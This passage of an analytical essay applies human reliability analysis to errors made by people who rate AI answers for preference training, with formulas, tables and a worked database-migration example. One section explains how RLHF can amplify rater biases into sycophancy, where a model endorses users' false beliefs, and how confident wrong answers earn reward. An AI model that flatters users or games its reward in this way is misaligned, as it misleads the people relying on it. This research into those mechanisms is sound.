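Ghafouri and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that the raters simply weren't paying attention, but they reply that the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, and that they vary with wording and content. Another is that existing statistical models of noisy raters could account for these inconsistencies. They accept that such models exist but think the four kinds of label need different treatment, because a non-attitude should be thrown out, whereas a constructed preference still carries some information. This seems right, but it requires telling the two apart, and they concede that the categories overlap. They also concede that choosing between two concrete answers is often easier than scoring an abstract quality, and that most raters probably do have a stable preference when one answer is clearly better.

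Raters sometimes disagree because they interpret a criterion differently, which is neither error nor noise. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can apply their reading consistently, so asking them to repeat items won't reveal the difference. Both raters are right unless the guidelines were meant to settle what "helpful" means, in which case the guidelines need rewriting. A reasonable compromise for HRA would be to calculate HEPs only where the standard gives a clear answer, as with factual claims and explicit rules, and to report the rest as disagreement.

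### From agreement rate to error rate

For items that do have a right answer, the agreement rate gives a rough estimate of the HEP even if nobody knows what the right answers are. Suppose two raters each choose between A and B, and each errs at rate *e*, independently of the other. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate *a* is:

$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

Solving for *e* gives:

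$$e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

If the raters agree on 73% of pairs, each of them errs on about 16%. An error rate of 84% would also produce 73% agreement, so agreement alone can't rule it out. The same reasoning applies to a comparison with an expert. If a rater agrees with the expert on 73% of pairs and the expert is wrong on 5%, the rater's error rate is about 24%, not the 27% on which they disagree.

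Independent errors are fairly easy to remove by majority vote. If each rater has an error rate of *e*, a majority of three is wrong only when at least two of them are, and the probability of that is 3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³, or about 7%. With five raters, it falls to about 3%.

Now suppose the errors cluster. On a tenth of the items, something misleads most people, and each rater errs 80% of the time. The answer might be fluent and wrong, for instance. On the other nine tenths each rater errs 9% of the time. The average error rate is still 16%, but agreement rises to 82%, because raters who are misled by the same thing agree with each other. Majority voting now works much less well:

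| Raters per item | Majority wrong, errors independent | Majority wrong, a tenth of items misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 7% | 11% |
| 5 | 3% | 10.0% |
| 7 | 1.6% | 9.8% |
| Very many | Close to 0% | 10% |

Adding raters beyond five barely reduces the error rate. It dips slightly below 10% and then slowly rises, because each extra rater makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the misleading tenth of items.

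The 82% agreement makes the raters look more accurate than they are. From that figure, the formula gives an error rate of 10% for each rater and about 3% for a majority of three, but the true rates are 16% and 11%. A manager who dismissed raters for disagreeing with their colleagues would make the labels worse on the misleading items, where the dissenters are right.

### The dependence formulas applied to a second rater

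HRA treats errors that tend to occur together as dependence, and THERP has a formula for it. The analyst picks one of five levels, from zero to complete, and calculates the probability that a second task fails given that the first one did. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five formulas are versions of one:

$$P(\text{second error} \mid \text{first error}) = d + (1-d)\,k$$

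Here *k* is the HEP the second task would have on its own, and *d* is the degree of dependence. SPAR-H uses the same levels. The table applies them to two raters who each err on 16% of items overall.

| Level | *d* | THERP formula | Second rater's HEP if the first erred | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | *k* | 0.16 | 3% | 73% |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 0.20 | 3% | 74% |
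| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 0.28 | 4% | 77% |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + *k*)/2 | 0.58 | 9% | 87% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16% | 100% |

Agreement rises with each row of the table, even though neither rater becomes more accurate. Low dependence makes little difference here because the raters already err often. For a plant operator with an HEP of 0.001, low dependence would raise the probability of a second error about fiftyfold, to 0.051.

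In SPAR-H, the analyst chooses the level of dependence by asking whether the same crew performs both tasks, whether the tasks are close together in time and place, and whether any new cues appear between them. But raters who never influence each other can still make dependent errors, because they read the same text and it can mislead them both. The raters in the example with the misleading tenth could be strangers who label the same item from different cities a week apart. They would seem close to independent by SPAR-H's criteria, yet their errors have a *d* of about a third, between moderate and high.

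Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, put more weight on this kind of cause. They trace dependence to a wrong understanding of the situation that persists from one task to the next, and note that errors by different crews may still be dependent, because a whole organisation can share a mindset. They add that a slip or lapse by someone who understands the situation does not make a second error more likely, but a mistake does. A second rater should therefore catch most misclicks but miss many of the sincere errors about the pharmacology, which are probably more common.

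In their account, only new information that is good enough to change the person's mind reliably breaks dependence. For the two medicines, a second rater with access to a drug-interaction database would do more to break dependence than five raters without it. The first condition they list as encouraging dependence is a lack of feedback, which is normal for raters.

SPAR-H also has a rule for checkers. A third error in a sequence counts as at least moderately dependent on the earlier ones, and a fourth as at least highly dependent. Whaley and colleagues restrict the rule to checkers who stand over the operator's shoulder, in cases where the relationship between the two matters. It might fit a reviewer who glances at a trusted colleague's label and clicks approve, but it doesn't fit a second rater who can't see the first label.

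The NRC has since developed separate dependence guidance, IDHEAS-DEP. Under this guidance, the analyst works out how the first failure changes the conditions for the next action and adjusts the performance-shaping factors to match. When raters work separately, the first rater's error doesn't change the second rater's conditions, so the analyst would have to look for causes that affect both from the start, such as a confusing guideline. If the analyst has already raised both raters' HEPs because of that guideline, adding dependence for the same reason may count its effect twice.

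The THERP values for *d* had no documented basis, and the handbook itself recommended revising them once data became available. Yang and Park rearrange the formula so that analysts can estimate *d* from counts:

$$d = \frac{m - wk}{w(1-k)}$$

Here *w* is the number of times the first task failed and *m* is the number of times both failed. If two raters label the same 1,000 test items, the first might get 161 wrong and the second might get 71 of those 161 wrong too. With *k* at 0.161, *d* is then 0.33.

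Yang and Park tried this on student operators starting up a simulated reactor. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%, but each pair had only 12 to 16 trials and one or two double failures. They also set *k* to SPAR-H's 0.001, although the students failed the first action in 6% to 33% of trials. If the students were about as bad at the second action, many of the double failures were probably coincidence. Labelling programmes could get much better estimates, because a few thousand test items with known answers would produce hundreds of double errors.

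### Statistical models of raters

Most programmes don't have known answers for more than a small sample of items. Statisticians have developed models that estimate the right answers and the raters' error rates together. Dawid and Skene published an early and influential one in 1979. It gives each rater a separate error rate for each true label, so it can represent a strict rater who often flags harmless replies but seldom misses a harmful one. The estimation goes round in a loop:

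1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates by comparing their labels with the guesses.
3. Recalculate the probability of each true label, giving more weight to the raters who now look more reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Suppose one rater who is right 90% of the time chooses A, and two raters who are each right 70% of the time choose B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) ÷ (0.7/0.3)², or about 1.65. The model therefore gives A a probability of 62% and selects it, even though most of the raters chose B.

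This works because the model assumes that raters err independently once the true label is fixed. That assumption fails badly on items that mislead 80% of raters. The model would normally infer that the popular wrong answer is true and underestimate the accuracy of the raters who got it right. GLAD, a later model, adds a difficulty for each item, but even the highest difficulty only reduces raters' accuracy to chance, so GLAD can't represent items on which competent raters do much worse than guessing.

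Chew and colleagues separate the causes of error in more detail. In their basic model, the tendency of rater *i* to label item *j* correctly on occasion *t* is a sum:

$$Y^*_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

The true label is *μ*, and *β* is the item's difficulty for all raters. *ρ* is a rater's stable tendency. For example, someone with no medical background might mislabel a claim about vitamin D every time. *σ* is momentary noise. After a bad night, a rater might label "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is" false despite knowing it is true. An extended version gives each rater their own true label, to allow for legitimate differences in interpretation. A curve such as the logistic function then converts the sum of the terms into a probability.

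HRA's performance-shaping factors fit into this model. Complexity belongs with item difficulty, training with the rater's tendency, and fatigue and haste with momentary noise. Adding a term inside a logistic function multiplies the odds of an error, and the multipliers in SPAR-H's correction formula do the same. A programme could therefore replace a SPAR-H multiplier directly with an odds ratio estimated from its own labels.

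One such ratio comes from the VariErr results, where ambiguity multiplied the odds of departing from the consensus by about 9, raising a typical rater's probability of doing so from roughly 6% to 35%. SPAR-H's largest multiplier for complexity is 5. This comparison makes the VariErr effect look stronger than it is, because Chew and colleagues identified the ambiguous items from the labels themselves, and whenever raters disagree about an item, at least one of them departs from the consensus. An HRA analyst needs warning signs that are visible before anyone labels the item. The features that were visible beforehand, such as sentence length and the overlap in wording between the two sentences, predicted almost nothing.

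Chew and colleagues also tested whether the raters seemed to share one truth, by modelling which raters accepted whose labels in the later review. If raters share one truth, most of the variation should come from the items, whereas if they have different truths, more should come from individual raters and from pairs who see things alike. The variance was 1.16 for the person judging, 0.94 for the item, 0.23 for the pairing of the two raters and 0.02 for the person who wrote the label. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the data better. However, the item variance looks too large for individual truths to be the full explanation, and differences between judges could simply mean that some people are harsher than others. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two raters might agree because they use the same shortcut or learned from the same examples.

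The study did not measure fatigue, time on task or working conditions, so its momentary noise is just the error left unexplained. Neither of its two standards, consensus and self-review, can detect errors that all the raters share. If all four raters misread a sentence in the same way and stand by their reading two months later, both standards are wrong and the item's measured error rate is zero.

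### How shared errors enter a reward model

A reward model that uses the Bradley–Terry formula fits the proportion of raters who choose each answer. Suppose answer A is plainly better and raters err independently on 16% of comparisons. With enough labels, the gap between A's score and the other answer's settles at ln(0.84/0.16), or 1.66, which is smaller than it would be with perfect raters but still places A higher. On a pair where 80% of raters choose the worse answer, the gap is ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, so the reward model scores the worse answer higher, and collecting more labels makes the estimate of that gap more precise without correcting it.

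Reward models also generalise, so if most of the misleading answers share a feature, such as a confident tone, the model may learn to score that feature highly, even in answers that no rater has seen.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working conditions could produce shared errors of this kind. Their paper sets out a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and reports no evidence that the effect exists. They propose that raters under sustained strain may come to favour replies that validate the user immediately and unconditionally. If a fraction *f* of labels comes from raters in this state, and the state raises the probability of choosing the validating reply by *δ*, the overall probability rises from *p*₀ to:

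$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

If a fifth of labels are affected and the shift is 15 percentage points, an evenly balanced pair goes from 0.50 to 0.53. Adding raters does not reduce the shift, even if they are independent, because it is always in the same direction.

Correlation between raters also makes the data less informative than they look. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with a standard formula from survey statistics. If raters are in groups of *n* and labels within each group have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand raters in groups of 200 provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters, so the 0.1 is only an illustration.

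The evidence that data workers are under strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, where people see violent and abusive material. It is less clear whether preference raters face similar conditions. The most direct test would check whether a rater's preference for validating replies grows with exposure to distressing content, but only labelling companies and AI developers hold the records this requires. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk instead propose a pilot study comparing three versions of an open model on 200 prompts. It would show whether their measures of emotional style work, but they say it could not show where the style came from.

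### How training can amplify them

A shift from 0.50 to 0.53 sounds negligible, and in the reward model it adds only 0.12 to the score gap. Training the answering model can make it much larger. During this training, developers normally penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. If *λ* is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

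Here π_ref is the starting model's probability of giving answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *r* is the score. An extra 0.12 in the score gap multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by *e* to the power 0.12/*λ*. The odds rise by 13% when *λ* is 1 and more than triple when *λ* is 0.1, which would turn two equally likely answers into a 77% and 23% split. Real training stops short of the ideal, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but are little guide to the size of the effect in any actual model.

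Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user's stated beliefs even when they are wrong, is the best-documented candidate for a shared error that grows this way. Sharma and colleagues, cited by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, analysed existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), by Shapira and colleagues, notes that some kinds of sycophancy increase after RLHF, but that earlier work had not established whether the reward model, the training algorithm or the combination was responsible.

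Shapira and colleagues analysed the problem formally, using the same Bradley–Terry model. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's summary, the direction in which behaviour drifts depends on the covariance, across the answers that the starting model gives, between agreeing with the user and receiving a high score. For small amounts of training this reduces to a comparison of averages. If *q* is the share of answers that agree with the user, the covariance is:

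$$q(1-q) \times (\text{mean score if agreeing} - \text{mean score if not})$$

Suppose the starting model endorses a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and these answers score 0.3 higher on average than the others. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.048, so light training with *λ* at 1 should raise the share of such answers to about 25%. If *λ* is 0.1 and the score advantage is the same for every such answer, the share reaches 83%.

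Because the result depends on averages, raters can favour sycophantic answers in some comparisons without making the model more sycophantic, provided they mark such answers down heavily enough in others. An HRA of labelling would therefore need to estimate the direction of errors as well as their number. A 16% error rate is much less dangerous if the errors favour flattering and unflattering answers equally than a 5% error rate in which every error favours flattery.

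Noise in human preference data rarely changes which answer scores higher, but training can exploit even a small bias. Lambert's rule of thumb that these data are noisy but low in bias is therefore only partly reassuring. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite synthetic experiments by Gao and colleagues, who treated a large reward model's scores as the truth and trained against an imperfect copy of that model. Scores from the copy kept rising after scores from the original had begun to fall. Related work found a similar pattern in methods that skip the reward model.

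The usual test of a reward model, which checks how well it predicts preference labels held back from training, won't catch errors that the raters share. If the same raters produced those labels under the same conditions, a reward model that has learned their shared errors will score better than one that hasn't. To find these errors, developers need a sample of items whose answers come from elsewhere, such as a specialist with more time, a reference source or a recorded outcome.

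## A human reliability analysis of a labelling task

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a human reliability analysis (HRA) of AI data labelling or preference rating. The closest precedent is *Categorization Errors for Data Entry in Maintenance Work-Orders* (Sexton, Hodkiewicz and Brundage, 2019), which uses HRA to study the errors factory maintenance technicians make when they record repairs. Like raters, technicians have to reduce something complicated to one of the options on a screen, and other people then use the result as data.

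### Errors in maintenance records

A technician who has fixed a leaking seal records the fault by choosing categories from drop-down menus. Sexton and colleagues count an entry as an error if it is useless for later analysis. A common example is choosing "miscellaneous" and typing an explanation instead of choosing a specific category.

They first broke the task into steps. The technician recalls the symptoms, works out how they are connected and decides what kind of fault it was. The technician can enter a routine fault straight into the database. For any other fault, the technician translates it into the database's terms, picks a category and looks for it in the menus, repeating this until something fits or time runs out.

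They then listed nine "unsafe acts", or specific errors that could occur at these steps, and matched each to a CREAM failure mode, which has a basic error probability.

| Unsafe act | CREAM failure mode | Basic probability |
|---|---|---|
| Not observing all the relevant symptoms | Observation not made | 0.003 |
| Forgetting significant symptoms | Delayed interpretation | 0.01 |
| Not knowing enough about how the machine works | Faulty diagnosis | 0.2 |
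| Meeting a fault unlike any seen before | Missed action | 0.03 |
| Selecting irrelevant features or the wrong type of fault | Faulty diagnosis | 0.2 |
| Misunderstanding what the database is for | Inadequate plan | 0.01 |
| Finding no suitable category in the database | Missed action | 0.03 |
| Choosing the wrong category | Action on wrong object | 0.0005 |
| Giving up the search too early | Observation not made | 0.003 |

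They also identified twelve performance-shaping factors (PSFs). Five describe the technician: breadth of experience, depth of experience with this type of fault, training, problem-solving ability and computer literacy. The others are the time available, the delay between the repair and the paperwork, written procedures, interface design, how much of the machine the technician could see, communication with the machine's operator, and communication with management. CREAM's standard conditions covered six of these factors. For the other six, Sexton and colleagues proposed staff surveys and statistics from past records.

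The analysis did not include scoring the PSFs, so it produced no final human error probabilities (HEPs). It also did not include a count of errors in real records. But the basic probabilities are already high. Using the largest one at each step gives a non-routine record about a 51% chance of at least one failure, or 39% if ignorance of the machine is counted only once.

The highest and lowest values in the table differ by a factor of 400, so the estimate depends heavily on how the analyst classifies an error. CREAM's 0.0005 is for acting on the wrong object, such as reaching for one switch and pressing its neighbour. Sexton and colleagues apply it to technicians who choose the wrong category because they don't know the categories, although they class this as an error of knowledge. Such a technician would surely choose the wrong category more than once in 2,000 records. An analyst could easily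 misclassify errors in preference labels the same way, because every label ends with a click, and treating a wrong label as a click on the wrong object would predict almost no errors.

Sexton and colleagues concede that some of their matches are loose and that nobody has validated CREAM for data entry. They chose CREAM as an example, and in a footnote they quote its inventor, Hollnagel, calling the method obsolete.

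### Related work on AI

In *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024) focus mainly on operators who work alongside an AI system, but they also mention people who train one by giving it feedback. They set this case aside because hazardous industries are unlikely to let a system learn by trial and error, though they add in brackets that an analysis of the trainer's reliability "could in itself be interesting".

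Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk link preference labels to working conditions, but they do not use HRA or measure error rates. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) predicts errors in ratings of search results from features of the rater, the task and the session. It fits a statistical model to errors that auditors have already found, whereas HRA tries to estimate the probability of error beforehand from a description of the work.

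Researchers who train AI on preferences have often assumed a constant rate of rater error. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early RLHF paper, assumes a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that the earlier paper never explained this figure. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark that uses simulated raters, represents mistakes by flipping preferences with a fixed probability. Both assumptions make this kind of error equally likely at the start and end of a shift.

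### The steps of one comparison

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a chatbot how to move the shop's database to a new server without losing any orders. Answer A's method is to close the shop, copy the database and reopen on the new server. Answer B is better organised and sounds more confident, but its method copies the database while the shop is still open, so orders that arrive after the copy never reach the new server. Each answer is about 500 words long. A rater's label counts as wrong if an experienced database engineer with plenty of time would choose the other answer.

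The rater works alone against a timer. The Guardian report reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) describes similar work. One rater of Google's models had to read, fact-check and rate responses of roughly 500 words, at first in 30 minutes per task and later in 15.

| Step | Likely failure | Factors that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the prompt | Overlooks "without losing any orders" | Time, fatigue |
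| Read both answers | Skims B and misses the order of its steps | Time, fatigue, length and layout of the answers |
| Check claims | Skips the check, or checks and doesn't see the problem | Time, expertise, guidelines, access to references |
| Weigh criteria | Lets B's clearer writing outweigh the lost orders | Guidelines, training, persuasive style |
| Choose | Can't tell which is better and guesses | Freedom to skip, pressure to finish |
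| Record | Means A but clicks B | Button layout, fatigue |

The rater may be able to recover from some of these failures. Someone who misreads the prompt may notice the mistake when answer A explains why the shop has to close, and someone who misclicks may see the wrong answer highlighted. But if the rater doesn't check B's method, nothing later in the task is likely to expose the flaw, because B reads smoothly to the end. Checking is also the easiest step to skip, since the label looks the same whether or not the rater did it.

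Someone other than the rater may decide to leave out the fact check. According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, contractors who graded Google's Bard chatbot sometimes had as little as three minutes per task. For some tasks, the guidelines told them to rely on what they knew or a quick web search, and said a rigorous fact check was not needed. A rater who chose B under those guidelines would have followed the procedure correctly and still produced a wrong label. An HRA would record this as a fault in the procedure.

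Employers can also remove the option to skip a prompt at the choosing stage. Android Authority quotes an instruction telling reviewers of Google's Gemini to skip prompts that needed critical expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* describes later guidance that told contractors to rate the parts they understood and add a note that the subject was outside their area. The note preserves some information only if whoever uses the rating reads it. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports Google's statement that its raters' feedback helps measure how well its systems work and does not directly affect its models. If so, wrong ratings would distort Google's measurements rather than its models' training.

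### The probability of a failed judgement

Suppose the rater works under the same three conditions as in the earlier SPAR-H example. A careful person needs 15 minutes for this comparison and the timer allows 15, so time is barely adequate (10). The comparison is moderately complex (2), because the rater must work through the order of events to find the flaw. The rater is near the end of a long day, so fitness for duty is degraded (5). The analyst leaves the other five factors at nominal.

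As before, the raw HEP is 1.0, which SPAR-H's correction reduces to 0.50. With normal time, the HEP falls to 0.10. The table shows the effect of improving one condition at a time. For consistency, every row includes the correction, so the 0.10 becomes 0.09. The last column adds the effects of the same multipliers, as IDHEAS-ECA does with its own weights.

| Conditions | HEP, multiplying | HEP, adding |
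|---|---|---|
| Short of time, moderately complex, tired | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Same, but with normal time | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Same, but with a rested rater | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Same, but with a simpler comparison | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| All conditions nominal | 0.01 | 0.01 |

These numbers are only illustrations, since the multipliers come mostly from plant control rooms. The worksheets' rule for when to apply the correction can also distort differences between rows. Simplifying the comparison leaves only two negative factors, too few for the correction, so the HEP would be an uncorrected 0.50, the same as for the harder comparison. A manager who followed the worksheets exactly would conclude that simplifying the task does not reduce the chance of error.

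Multiplying the factors rather than adding them changes the result in the first row more than threefold, and HRA has no settled answer on which to do. Baweja and colleagues interviewed eight developers of and researchers on HRA methods, who had no strong views on the question and generally said that their method's formula (often multiplication) was a historical convention. The few papers that test the question directly seem to support adding. However, most of the developers believed that the factors influence one another, which could justify multiplying. Baweja and colleagues recommend experiments that vary three factors at a time. A labelling programme could run one fairly cheaply by varying time limits, session lengths and difficulty.

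With IDHEAS-ECA's values, simplifying the task helps slightly more than giving the rater more time, whereas in SPAR-H more time helps far more. Suppose the rater has to keep three relationships in mind to see the flaw in B (base HEP of 0.045 for understanding) and the criteria are ambiguous (0.01 for decision-making). The rater is also rushing and has been working for more than four hours. Combining all the functions gives an HEP of about 0.13. Removing the rush lowers it to 0.08, while keeping the rush but reducing the relationships from three to two lowers it to 0.07.

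### From failed judgements to wrong labels

A rater who fails to judge the answers still has to choose one, and a guess is right half the time. The label error rate is therefore about half the HEP for diagnosis. Under the worst conditions in the table, that is 25% if the factors multiply, or 7.5% if they add. Likewise, the 10% chance of a random answer in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* produces 5% wrong labels. This halving doesn't apply to the flips in *B-Pref*, because a flip reverses whatever the simulated rater had chosen.

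Misclicks also reverse the rater's choice. Clicking is quick however long the answers are, so only fatigue should affect it. Fatigue raises SPAR-H's nominal error probability for actions from 0.001 to 0.005, which adds about a quarter of a percentage point to the 25%.

Halving the HEP assumes that failed judgements have no direction. In this example they probably do, because a rater who misses the flaw in B is left comparing style, and B has the better style. If *g* is the share of failed judgements that end in a vote for the worse answer, then:

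$$\text{label error rate} \approx \text{HEP} \times g$$

With an HEP of 0.50, the label error rate is 25% if *g* is 0.5 and 40% if *g* is 0.8. If the correct answer were also better written, *g* might be 0.2 and the error rate 10%. None of the four methods estimates *g*. They are designed for tasks in which failing to diagnose a fault counts as a failure whatever the operator does next.

Published error rates vary too much to test the estimate. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports that people comparing clips of video games made mistakes on 5% to 10% of labels. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) cites an earlier study by Brown and colleagues with error rates of 12% to 37%. The added estimate (7.5%) falls in the first range and the multiplied estimate (25%) in the second. These rates also come from research on training agents by reinforcement learning, not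 from comparisons of long technical answers, so a match would mean little.

If the HEP were known, developers could use it when they fit the reward model. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* describes a version of the preference formula that includes random answers. With *u* as the probability of a random answer, it becomes:

$$P'(A \succ B) = (1-u)\,P(A \succ B) + \frac{u}{2}$$

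Suppose A is so much better that every rater who judges properly picks it. With *u* at 0.50, 75% of labels favour A. The plain Bradley–Terry formula would fit a score gap of only 1.1, as if A were modestly better. A developer who set *u* to 0.50 for labels made under these conditions, and to 0.01 for labels made under good ones, would avoid mistaking the effect of haste for a small difference in quality. This works only if failed judgements are random. If they favour the confident answer, the adjusted formula would still treat that bias as a real preference.

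### Factors missing from the existing lists

Labelling guidelines partly fit under "procedures", which all four methods cover in some form. But a plant procedure sets out how to reach a goal operators already understand, such as cooling the reactor, while a labelling guideline also has to define a good answer. If it doesn't specify whether a serious error outweighs clear writing, raters have to decide that themselves. US data workers in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* complain of unclear evaluation metrics, as well as time pressure and inadequate training. An analyst would need to rate separately whether the guidelines are clear, whether they cover the case and whether they permit the necessary checks.

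Pay per item gives raters a reason to hurry even when they have no time limit. SPAR-H handles this badly because it treats a rater with no limit as having "expansive" time, which carries a multiplier of 0.01. The tired rater with the moderately complex comparison would then have an HEP of 0.001, even if the rater spent two minutes on it to earn more. IDHEAS-ECA handles this better because its weight for rushing can apply whatever the cause. It is unclear how common the problem is now. *The AI Training Rate Card*, AITraining.jobs' tracker of job advertisements, counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. Hourly pay removes the incentive to hurry, but a short timer can still make raters rush. The contractor in the Guardian's report paid its raters $16 to $21 an hour, according to Futurism.

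Persuasive style has no close equivalent in a power plant. A gauge can be misleading, but nobody has adjusted it to be convincing, whereas RLHF can train a chatbot to use the confident tone that raters reward, even in wrong answers. SPAR-H's multiplier of 50 for a misleading interface is the nearest match, but it concerns the display, and B's words would be just as misleading on a perfect screen. Style also affects *g*, so a multiplier on the HEP can't represent it fully.

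AI suggestions, such as a draft label or a critique of each answer, create a similar problem. Skogstad and colleagues note that an analyst could place an AI system under interface, complexity, training or even teamwork, but that nobody set the values for those factors with AI in mind. They would prefer new task types and factors. A single multiplier would be a poor choice, because a suggestion helps when it is right and can mislead when it is wrong. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of items, and raters mislabel 5% of those items and 60% of the items the AI gets wrong. Their overall error rate is 10.5%, and more than half of their errors come from the 10% of items on which the AI was wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking, would lead different raters to make the same errors.

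Fatigue is already on the lists, but the labelling company may not see the hours that cause it. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes people with full-time jobs who train AI in their off-hours. If one of them logs in at nine in the evening, the platform's records won't show the day's work that came before. Strain from distressing material can also carry over from other work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish raters who meet such material in the preference task from those who may bring the strain from safety labelling for the same vendor. They suggest estimating exposure from the share of sensitive prompts a rater has seen recently, and session length from timestamps. Neither measure would reveal a day job, so the analyst would have to ask raters whether they have one.

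### Changes the analysis would recommend

The most obvious change is to set the time limit by the length and difficulty of the answers, but its value depends on whether the factors multiply or add, which is disputed. At 15 minutes per comparison, a rater produces four labels an hour. If the factors multiply, an average of three are right and one is wrong, while a 30-minute limit would yield about 1.9 right and 0.1 wrong an hour. If the factors add, the 15-minute limit already yields 3.7 right and 0.3 wrong, and doubling the time mostly halves the amount of data. A programme should therefore find out which is closer to the truth before it pays for the extra time on every pair.

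Making the check easier looks like a safer choice, since both methods predict some benefit from a simpler task. The screen could list each answer's steps side by side, or the programme could ask a database specialist whether B loses orders and give the rater the result. Similarly, Sexton and colleagues recommend giving technicians diagrams of the machine to consult while they diagnose the fault. They also suggest pairing new staff with experienced staff. Pairing should help raters learn, but the two raters' errors would no longer be independent, so the programme should not count their labels as two separate votes.

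Raters should also be able to say that they can't judge a pair. Under the worst conditions in the table, 50 of 100 comparisons end in a failed judgement and 25 in a wrong label. If raters recognised half of those failures and skipped the pairs, they would submit 75 labels, of which 12 or 13 would be wrong. The error rate would drop from 25% to 17% with no extra time. Skipping would help least with the most persuasive wrong answers, because a rater who confidently believes B would not skip. The skipped pairs would need to go to someone who can judge them, or the training data would lose its hardest examples.

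Choosing raters by their background would probably do little for consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether age, education, income, politics and other characteristics predicted how inconsistent a rater was, and found small, unstable effects in both datasets. They did not test knowledge of the subject, which this comparison requires. A short test on databases would be more useful for choosing raters than information about their background. Redesigning the buttons would also achieve little, because misclicks account for a small share of the predicted errors.

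These recommendations all rest on borrowed multipliers, which a programme should replace with its own as soon as it can. Sexton and colleagues proposed estimating the weights by regression, but worried that factories had too few usable records. A labelling programme has plenty of records, and it could also run an experiment using comparisons that specialists have already settled. It could randomly assign these to raters with a 15-minute or 30-minute limit, either early or late in a session, and count the wrong labels in each group.

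## How well human reliability analysis predicts measured error rates

Researchers have compared HRA's predictions with the errors people made in power plants, aircraft and a simulated factory. Most estimates for routine work come within a factor of ten of the measured rate, but estimates for difficult diagnosis can be much further off. Two analysts who apply the same method to the same task often produce different estimates.

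### Estimates for routine work

The most favourable evidence comes from a 1997 study by Kirwan, one of several reviewed in *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008). Kirwan tested THERP, HEART and Justification of Human Error Data Information (JHEDI), a method used in the British nuclear industry. He took 30 tasks from a database of human errors, nearly all with error rates observed in plants or simulators. Thirty analysts, ten for each method, had two days to estimate the rates from descriptions of the tasks.

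On average, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the known rate. *Estimating the impact of label design on reducing the risk of medication errors*, which applies HEART to giving patients drugs, reports a range of 60% to 87%. The estimates tended to be higher for tasks with higher error rates, and this correlation was statistically significant for 23 of the 30 analysts. The analysts were poor judges of their own accuracy, and were overconfident about as often as underconfident.

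Accuracy within a factor of ten is a loose standard. If the true HEP is 0.01, any estimate from 0.001 to 0.1 meets it. That may be good enough for a plant that needs to know whether an error is likely once in 100 attempts or once in 100,000. But labelling error rates probably lie mostly between 1% and 50%, and someone who guessed 7% for every task without looking at any of them would be within a factor of ten of any rate in that range.

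Kirwan's tasks also excluded problems that people have to reason out from their own knowledge, which make up much of raters' work. The tasks involved practised skills or following rules, mostly in maintenance. Even so, analysts using THERP had difficulty modelling diagnosis consistently.

Maguire used HEART, a method from the nuclear industry, to estimate aircrew error rates in landing, hovering and transit. The estimates were within a factor of ten of rates calculated from US Army safety records. Crews tend not to report errors that cause no incident, so Maguire had to adjust the recorded rates before comparing them, and the match depends partly on that adjustment.

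### Predicting what control-room crews will do

The NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes a harder test at a full-scale reactor simulator in Halden, Norway. Fourteen crews of licensed operators dealt with simulated accidents, and 13 teams of analysts estimated how likely the crews were to fail at 15 tasks. The crews didn't know which accidents to expect. The staff who analysed the crews' performance had not seen the predictions, and the assessors reviewed the predictions before they saw how the crews had done.

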